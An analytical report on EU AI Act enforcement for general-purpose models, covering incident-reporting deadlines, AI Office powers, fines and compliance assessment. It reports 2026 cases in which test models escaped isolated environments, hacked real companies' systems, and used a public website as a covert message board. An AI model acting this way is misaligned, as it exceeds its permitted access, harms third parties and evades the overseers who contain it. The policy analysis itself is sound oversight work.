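The provider may look at the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without permission. It also promises not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for their testing or for publishing what they find. Suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account would break this promise. The protection applies as long as the evaluators:

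- don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the provider has expressly allowed it;
- don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and handle any they come across with care;
- don't intentionally use their access for anything that seriously endangers public safety;
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

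The procedure in the last condition can delay publication by up to 30 business days, about six weeks, from when the provider learns of the findings. The provider can ask for longer only if this is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The provider has an interest in claiming this exception when the findings are embarrassing, and the Code doesn't specify who settles a disagreement.

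On a natural reading, the promise protects only evaluators given this special access. Researchers who test a model through an ordinary account, or who investigate an incident from outside, would have to rely on other laws. Yet these researchers can find things that a provider's chosen evaluators miss, as happened with one of OpenAI's incidents in 2026.

### The reporting clock

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. The Code does, and the deadline depends on the harm that the model directly or indirectly led to:

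| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack, theft of the weights, or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

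The reporting deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the harm. The provider needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that its model caused the harm. The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere, and they have an exception for "exceptional circumstances".

A provider has twice as long to report a death as a cyber-attack, probably because an attack can still be spreading when the report arrives, so a few days may make more difference.

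An incident can belong to several categories. Suppose criminals use the provider's model to lock hospitals out of their patient records. That is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the provider has five days to report it. If the hospitals can restore the records from backups, the disruption is probably not irreversible and the two-day deadline doesn't apply. If a patient dies because an ambulance had to go elsewhere, the ten-day deadline applies as well, but the provider will already have had to report the attack.

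In the initial report, the provider gives the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. It names the model, describes the evidence of the model's involvement, and explains what it is doing in response and what it thinks the authorities should do. It can leave the root cause analysis for later, but it has to note anything it doesn't yet know.

The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. To resolve an incident, it must repair the harm where possible, and also assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Restoring the patient records would not be enough if the model would help the next gang in the same way. The dates for the hospital attack might look like this:

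| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March 2027 | The provider learns that the attackers used its model |
| 8 March | Deadline for the initial report |
| 5 April | Deadline for the first update, if the initial report went in on 8 March |
| 3 May | Deadline for the second update |
| 20 May | The provider finishes fixing its safeguards and resolves the incident |
| 19 July | Deadline for the final report |

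The Commission has published a template for these reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, points out that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so a provider would be wise to state this itself.

A provider has to look for incidents by searching police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and it has to tell customers and users how to report incidents directly. It also has to start keeping records before an incident happens, because logs may be gone by the time it hears of one. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

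Under the Code, and in the Commission's view, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal wonders whether this will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable because a final report has to describe any safeguards that failed, and the AI Office could use that description to show they were inadequate. Still, a provider that hides an incident risks a second breach if someone else discovers it.

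### What makes an incident serious

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, is narrower than the Code's list. It lists deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not cybersecurity breaches.

The Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, reads some technical files and leaves without damaging anything. Under the Code, the provider would have five days to report the breach if it was serious. But the provider could argue that this was not a serious incident under the Act, because nobody died, nothing broke and the files contained no personal data. The AI Office would then have to show that one of the Act's categories applied, perhaps by treating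 a costly intrusion as serious harm to property. DLA Piper reports widespread complaints from industry that terms in the definition are vague or undefined.

An incident that could have been serious but wasn't is a "near miss". A provider doesn't have to report it separately, though it may have to update its Model Report. The distinction gives the provider considerable discretion, because it is usually the first to judge how serious an incident was.

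### The incidents of 2026

The best-known case began with an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to MLex (2026), unreleased models left their isolated test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Pană (2026), in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*, reported on 22 July that the models had compromised the platform's production infrastructure, the systems its customers use. This fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI would have had five days to report it after learning of its models' involvement.

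Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI must therefore have reported its incident by 22 July. Whether the company met the five-day deadline depends on when it realised that its own models were responsible.

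Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. These breaches also fit the five-day category, at least if they were serious. According to the official, Anthropic told the Commission before the announcement and was due to send more information, but it is unclear from this account whether it filed a formal incident report. The AI Office later decided that the documents the two AI companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies information requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

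On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after wrongly judging that this was within the scope of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The mistake doesn't change the reporting deadline, because the Code's categories depend on the harm and not on the model's intent. If the breaches were serious, Google had five days from learning of them to report them to the AI Office. Soares doesn't mention such a report, so it is unclear whether Google made one.

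OpenAI handled two other incidents differently. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A week later, Euractiv reported that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

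OpenAI says its agents used the RubyGems registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. There may have been nothing to report if OpenAI's account is correct. But if the researchers are right and the breach was serious, OpenAI should have reported it by 16 September even if it first heard of the incident from them, and months earlier if it already knew.

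Soares says the Act required the missing RubyGems report. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported. It suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the one incident the company is known to have reported also seems to be the worst. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

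In September, the Commission urged AI developers to take incident reporting seriously. Later that month, on 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The framework should speed up reporting, but it won't settle which incidents OpenAI considers serious enough to report to the AI Office. The Commission's scientific panel is concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

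### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI may not have had to report even the Hugging Face incident. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Euronews' report on the Commission's investigation, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), focuses on this dispute.

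Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company whose agent escapes during development has put that agent into service. He doesn't think this is a good outcome, and told MLex that the Act is not enough to regulate frontier models, particularly on cybersecurity.

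The Act's text solidly supports this reading. Article 2 determines the scope of the whole Act, so an activity that it excludes can't breach Article 55. The Act covers a general-purpose model's provider only once the model is on the EU market. Providers can also come within scope by putting something into service, but only if it is an AI system. When a model breaks out of a test, its developer hasn't sold it or supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, similarly describes the Act as product legislation and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

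But the Act regulates some things before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, often before training starts. This duty would make little sense if Article 2(8) excluded everything before release. Article 55(1)(b) also names development as a source of the risks that providers must assess and mitigate.

Scannell's side can answer both points. The duty to notify could be a specific exception, which would suggest that lawmakers were explicit when they wanted a rule to apply early. Article 55(1)(b) could apply from release onwards and still require the provider to deal with risks that arose earlier, such as a hidden flaw from training. The second answer is convincing, but the first is weaker because the duty to notify is not worded as an exception to Article 2(8).

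On the other side, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Supporters of this view can point to the last part of Article 2(8), which excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, also believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs and that the AI Office mainly lacks political backing and resources.

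The exception for real-world testing is of limited help. The Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data. An escape from an isolated environment hardly fits that definition, since nobody meant the model to leave. The exception fits better when evaluators deliberately connect a model to the live internet, as AISI did in the exercise where Claude Mythos 5 affected real people. Even then, the exception only removes the exemption, and under the ordinary rule on scope the model would still have to be on the market.

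The Code is clearer, because its first recital calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release, and Commitment 9 applies to incidents over the same period. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, so under their own commitments they should report a serious escape even if the model is unreleased. But the Code adds no legal duties, so the AI Office could penalise a signatory for not reporting only if the Act applied. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin nevertheless suggests that regulators check whether companies are keeping these commitments (quoted by Soares).

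### Models in use inside the company

Whether the Act applies may depend on whether the company was only testing the model or also using it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act plausibly covers internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use a model. The exception is a model that the company developed and uses solely for scientific research. Testing before internal deployment is probably exempt.

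Suppose an unreleased model escapes from a security evaluation after a company's engineers have used it to write code for a month. On Pistillo's reading, the company could not easily claim the exemption, because the model was already in use. If the model had stayed in the test environment until it escaped, the exemption would probably apply. One of Pistillo's arguments depends on a company putting a system into service "for own use in the Union", so that argument might not cover a model that only staff in California use.

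Whether the Article 2(8) exemption applies also depends on what the company has already released. The Commission treats whatever a provider later does to its own model as part of that model's lifecycle. Article 2(8) covers only what happens before release, so it would give Anthropic and Google little protection if the Claude or Gemini models in the summer's incidents were versions of models already on the EU market. OpenAI has a better argument for the exemption if its models were entirely new.

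### What the Commission has said

The Commission has given three accounts of its position that don't quite match. In early September, it told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This goes further than Pistillo, who would leave most testing out. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption does cover such escapes.

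Later that month, the Commission told Soares that a provider's duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But in October, an anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

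The September and October statements are compatible if providers have duties during testing but the Commission chooses not to enforce them until a model escapes. That would be a workable policy, though a provider could fairly ask for its basis in the Act. Impact on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk but not of its rule on which models it covers, so an escaped model could have a large impact on the market without being on it.

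The comparison with a virus explains why someone should be responsible for an escape, but not why the AI Act should apply, because the Act is mostly about products and governments usually regulate laboratories through separate rules. Soares reports that Gori sees a related problem in EU product liability law, where manufacturers can defend themselves by arguing that they never meant to release a product. If AI companies could use the same defence, regulators would need to examine what the companies had done to prevent the escape.

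The October position also does little to prevent escapes. Precautions such as isolation and monitoring have to be in place while the model is still in testing, and the official said the Commission would not enforce the Act at that stage. A company that took too few precautions would therefore face the AI Office only if its model escaped.

Scannell's reading seems the better one for a new model that nobody has used outside a test. The Commission has a much stronger case when staff already rely on the model, or when another version is on the market. Even if Scannell is right, a company that later releases the model has to assess its risks first, and an earlier escape is strong evidence about loss of control. The AI Office would then learn of the escape from the Model Report, possibly months later. If the company never released the model, the Office might not learn of the escape at all.

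## How the AI Office checks and enforces

The AI Office doesn't have to rely on what providers choose to report. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and impose fines. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so each provider answers to one regulator. Under the EU's data protection law, national authorities in 27 countries share the work, and this has slowed enforcement, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

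| Step | When the office can take it | What protects the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | The dialogue is informal, so the provider can decline to answer |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs documents or answers to assess compliance | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | The provider can object to the outside experts |
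| Required measures (Article 93) | When they are necessary and appropriate | The provider can offer commitments of its own |
| Fine (Article 101) | When the provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently | The provider can see the file, reply and go to court |

The office can skip steps. For instance, it can fine a provider for a misleading answer without ever testing the provider's model.

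### Dialogue and requests for information

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, technical compliance dialogues are the office's "first tool of choice". They began in 2025, before the office had any formal powers, and the Commission expected them to continue or intensify after August 2026. In the hospital example, officials might ask why nobody was defending the test network, and the provider might agree to repeat the test. The Act also lets the office open a "structured dialogue" before it formally requests information, access to a model or corrective measures.

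Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Signatories already send the AI Office their Frameworks and Model Reports, so requests are most useful for material the Code doesn't require them to send, such as the yearly review in which a provider records how often it broke its own rules.

A request has to specify the information required and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider is still responsible for what they write.

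If a provider doesn't answer a request for information, the Commission can send a new one, after which the provider risks a fine for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title probably borrows a distinction from EU competition law. Under that law, companies must answer a request made by formal decision but not a simple one, and the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer to either. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so a provider would be unwise to treat a simple request as optional.

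### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The office has also opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its general complaint tool covers only the AI systems that the office supervises, so members of the public don't seem to have a dedicated form for reporting concerns about a model.

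The Scientific Panel has more formal influence. Under Article 90, its 60 independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use any of its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can also request information. Under Article 91, it does so through the Commission.

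The panel was ready much later than the Commission had planned. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it could use its own powers. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

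The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code. They know what its drafters meant, but a provider might object to them advising on compliance with a text they helped write. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, monitorability and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. An alert about such incidents would give the office explicit grounds to test the models involved.

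### Testing the model itself

The office can evaluate a model if a provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It first has to consult the member states through the AI Board.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how much access the AI Office can demand when it evaluates a model. This can include the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and may extend to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't learn the test questions.

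Such a test could overturn a provider's decision. In the hospital example, the provider found that its model let attackers into a network 15% of the time. If the office gave the model better tools and the figure rose to 30%, the added harm would exceed the provider's own limit even with safeguards that stop 80% of the added attacks.

The office can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, or recruit others through an open call or a procurement procedure. When it assesses their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the office can still appoint these people when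 nobody else is qualified.

A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but it has no veto. To have an expert removed for not meeting the Act's criteria, it must prove this "manifestly and unequivocally".

### Ordering changes or withdrawal

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the wording adopted in 2024, the power to order compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, but not to the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can order better safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The power to take a model off the market has no such condition. The harsher measure is therefore easier to order on paper, although a court would probably find withdrawal disproportionate if better safeguards would have been enough.

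During a structured dialogue, the provider can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Christoph compares this to competition cases, where companies often settle without a finding that they broke the law. The provider in the hospital example might commit to strengthening its filters within a month and letting an outside team test them. Hospitals would be better protected much sooner than after a long dispute, but nobody would learn whether the original safeguards had been lawful.

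In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding of a breach and a risk of serious damage, for instance to people's health. This could be its most important power in an emergency, but it may be open to challenge because Articles 88 to 94 of the Act as adopted don't mention it.

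### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
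| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

The fixed sum is a much larger share of turnover for small companies. For the company with a turnover of €200 million, €15 million is 7.5% of a year's turnover. For fast-growing companies, the maximum fine is a smaller share of current turnover, because the calculation uses the previous year's figure. If a company's turnover has since doubled from €10 billion to €20 billion, its maximum fine is €300 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover.

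The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, not complying with a required measure, refusing access to a model, or not answering a request properly. Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to all four. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to provide proper information or access, but that figure appears to come from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities.

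If the maximum fine were lower for hiding a serious breach than for the breach itself, companies would have a reason to hide it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €200 million by hiding the breach and €600 million by admitting it. Because the maximum is the same for both, hiding a breach does not reduce the fine a company risks.

For a large provider, losing access to the EU market could still be a bigger threat than a fine. If it earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a little over six weeks off the market would cost it as much in sales as the maximum fine.

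Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The provider can ask for the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. Normally, only the provider's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file. The Court of Justice of the EU can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

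The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), republished by the Future of Life Institute, gives the Commission five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Any step the Commission takes in an investigation interrupts that period. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if it based its decision on misleading information.

### What the office has done since August 2026

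The office sent its first requests on 24 August. Some summaries give the date as 29 August, but newspapers reported on the requests on the 26th. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Copyright seems to have been the most common subject. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules, and had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data.

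The Commission asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said it wanted to know how they stop people, or AI, from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. These questions closely match the Code's requirements on security, external evaluation and monitoring.

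The AI Office did not send the questions to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This rewards companies that talk to the regulator early. It also makes a request hard for outsiders to interpret, since the office might suspect a breach or might only know less about that company than about others.

Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as Constantin reports. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

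By then, the office was also looking into particular incidents. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyber-attacks by their models. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It is unclear whether these questions were part of the October request or a second one.

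The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The issue concerns any provider that relies on monitoring, even one whose models have never escaped.

According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would show that the Commission was seriously considering a fine, but it wouldn't add new ways to gather evidence, because the Commission can already request information and test models.

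Besides the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing, a case about the best-known breaches would face a timing problem. Both companies' breaches happened before 2 August, when the article on fines began to apply, so the companies would probably argue that the Commission can't punish them retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued into August or later, such as an inadequate risk assessment that nobody had corrected.

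### Whether the office has enough people

The unit using these powers had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen told Parliament that this AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as now.

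By a rough calculation, the unit's 40 people could study the Model Reports for 30 frontier models in a year and fully test about 14 of the models, if they did nothing else. This assumes that ten providers each release three models a year, that four officials take three weeks to study each report, and that six people spend four weeks testing a model for each of the four specified risks. Studying the reports would then take 360 person-weeks, about a fifth of the 1,760 that 40 people can work in a year, and testing each model would take 96.

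They will also have other work, such as handling incidents and defending decisions in court. Under the AI Omnibus, the wider office now also supervises many AI systems that providers build on their own models. So it will have to choose which models to test, and providers will know that it won't check most of their results this way.

The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The EU also planned a call to build up its evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, and aimed to have it operational by 2027 (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then, the office probably can't test models nearly as fully as the law allows.

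### Cooperation or faster escalation

A small regulator has good reasons to start with cooperation. Providers know their models far better than officials do, and their engineers are likely to speak more freely when they don't expect a fine to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. A court case would tie up staff for years, and losing the first one on a contested point of law would weaken the office in later disputes.

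But informal dialogue has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the office had already found them insufficient. Delay also helps the providers. Anthropic released two new versions of Claude Mythos between the first requests in August and the reports of formal investigations in December, so the office may finish examining a model only after customers have moved on to its successor.

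Two members of the European Parliament, researchers such as Stuart Russell, and groups including Pour Demain want the office to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, they call on the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

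Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and soon opened others. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. The later stages can be slow, as the Commission imposed its first fine two years after opening the case against X in December 2023.

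The AI Office should probably use the powers that take less work early and often. A formal request takes little more work than an informal question, and a misleading answer to it is punishable. Christoph suggested asking every signatory to show how it was keeping its commitments, which would have given the office a common baseline for comparing them. Misleading answers would also make good first cases for fines, because the Commission could prove that an answer was misleading without first deciding what counts as adequate mitigation or state-of-the-art testing.

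Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies that develop frontier models. Such teams could notice a failing safeguard or an escape during testing that the office might otherwise not hear about for months. Existing rules allow officials the same access as a provider's employees, but only for a particular evaluation and on conditions the Commission has set in advance. A permanent presence would probably need either the company's consent or a change in the law.

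Placing five officials at each of ten developers would also take 50 staff, more than the whole safety unit has now. Officials who worked beside the same engineers for years might become reluctant to report them, so the office would have to rotate its teams. Most of these developers are American, and the US government might well object to a foreign regulator working inside them. It has reportedly already tried to delay British testing of new models.

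## Judging whether a developer has complied

When the AI Office investigates a provider, it has to decide whether the provider has complied. Researchers, journalists and customers also try to judge this, usually with much less evidence. They often treat three questions as one: whether the provider did what the Code says, whether that satisfies Article 55 of the Act, and whether the model's risk is in fact acceptable.

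### Three questions with different answers

In the hospital example, the provider's limit is €75 million of added harm a year. The table shows how the answers could differ for such a provider:

| What happens | Followed the Code? | Met Article 55? | Risk within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider does careful work but sends its Model Report a week late without permission | No | Probably | Yes, at €40 million |
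| It follows every measure, but criminals find an unforeseeable way past the safeguards | Yes | Probably | No, at €120 million |
| It uses the Code's exemption for weaker models and barely protects the weights | Yes | Perhaps not | Probably |
| It skips adversarial testing, and the model turns out to be harmless | No | No | Yes |

The late report breaks a deadline that exists only in the Code. The exemption in the third row also exists only in the Code, while Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk. The last provider cannot use its good luck as a defence. The last column depends on whose limit one uses, and a hospital director might well choose one below €75 million.

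Keeping all ten of the Code's commitments is strong evidence that a developer complies with the Act, but it isn't proof, because under the AI Omnibus codes of practice carry no presumption of conformity. Legal writers sometimes merge the first two questions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says compliance with the Code gives a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, and Martino Lena also writes of a presumption of compliance.

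Even after release, it is hard to establish whether the risk is acceptable. With safeguards that stop 80% of the added attacks, the hospital model raises the expected number of successful attacks from five a year to seven. If attacks occur independently, there would be seven or more in about 24% of years even without the model. A single year's count would therefore be weak evidence of whether the provider's estimate was right.

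### Why following the Code is hard to establish

The Code's main standards change as practice changes. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The state of the art goes further, and an "appropriate" measure can be either of these or something newer.

A provider that tested a model's hacking ability with short exercises in August 2025 could probably have defended that choice. It would struggle to defend the same choice in December 2026, now that evaluators use whole simulated networks. An official reviewing old work has to find out what the best available methods were at the time, and some companies may never have published theirs. Comparing a provider with its competitors isn't enough, because all of them could be behind the research.

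Much of the evidence also comes from the company under review. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes a claim that a model scored a certain percentage from a claim that it is safe enough, which includes a value judgement and takes more material to check. For one type of claim, a reader would need the training settings, the original model, the evaluation software and the reward model, which scores the model's answers during training. Companies almost never release the evaluation software or the reward model.

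Full Frameworks and Model Reports are also confidential, so outsiders who find no evidence of a test can't tell whether the company skipped it or kept it private. The same limitation applies to a count described in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch, and no safety disclosure for 813.

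The companies may have tested many of those models privately, so the 3.6% is only a publication rate. A customer could still reasonably refuse to rely on a model without published results. The AI Office has less reason to guess, because it can demand the missing evidence from a provider.

### Facts and judgements

Some of the Code's requirements are matters of fact, which an official can check against a date, a name or a document. Others need judgement, and most measures contain some of each:

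| Subject | What an official can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Framework (1.1, 1.4) | Whether the provider confirmed and delivered it on time | Whether it is state of the art |
| Risk acceptance (4.1) | Whether each specified risk has a measurable tier that the model hasn't reached | Whether the tiers are appropriate and the safety margin is sufficient |
| Safeguards (5.1) | Whether the filters in the Model Report are running | Whether they are robust enough |
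| Model Report (7.2, 7.3) | Whether it has five samples per evaluation and the conditions under which its reasoning would fail | Whether the justification is adequate |
| Responsibility (8.1, 8.2) | Whether a named executive outside research and products monitors risk | Whether that person has enough staff and information |
| Incidents (9.3) | Whether the first report arrived in time | Whether the incident was serious |

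Even factual questions can take some work to answer. An official can easily count five transcripts, but can't confirm that they were selected randomly, as required, without knowing how the provider chose them. The deadline for reporting a cyber-attack runs from when the provider learned that its model was involved, and the best evidence of that date may be in employees' messages.

A provider could meet every requirement in the middle column and still have a poor safety case. But these requirements are useful because a provider can't easily dispute that it missed a deadline, and outsiders without special access can sometimes find failures to comply.

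The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, did this in September 2026. It found that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint concerned Californian law, which allows a company to be fined for violating its own framework. The same method would work for the Code, because signatories must implement their Frameworks. However, the method can only reveal breaches of public, specific promises, so a company that promises less is harder to catch.

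Numbers can also reduce how much officials have to judge for themselves. In the hospital example, an official can calculate whether a red-team test was large enough to keep the cautious estimate of harm below €75 million. Officials still have to judge whether 95% confidence is enough, but they can debate that without first agreeing on what "sufficient" means.

### What the published comparisons measure

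Several groups have compared developers' practices with the Code or with similar criteria, but none of the comparisons below is a compliance score.

An Oxford study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the Code's third draft. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant quotes from at least five companies. This is decent evidence that the measures were not outlandish. But the study expressly doesn't assess legal compliance, and a relevant quote may describe a practice that falls well short of the measure.

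In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code with the published policies of eight developers on risk thresholds, safeguards (*Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025) and decision-making (*Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). The comparison is descriptive and gives no scores. The institute found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly described their thresholds in words. xAI had numerical limits but hadn't connected them to threat scenarios or particular safeguards.

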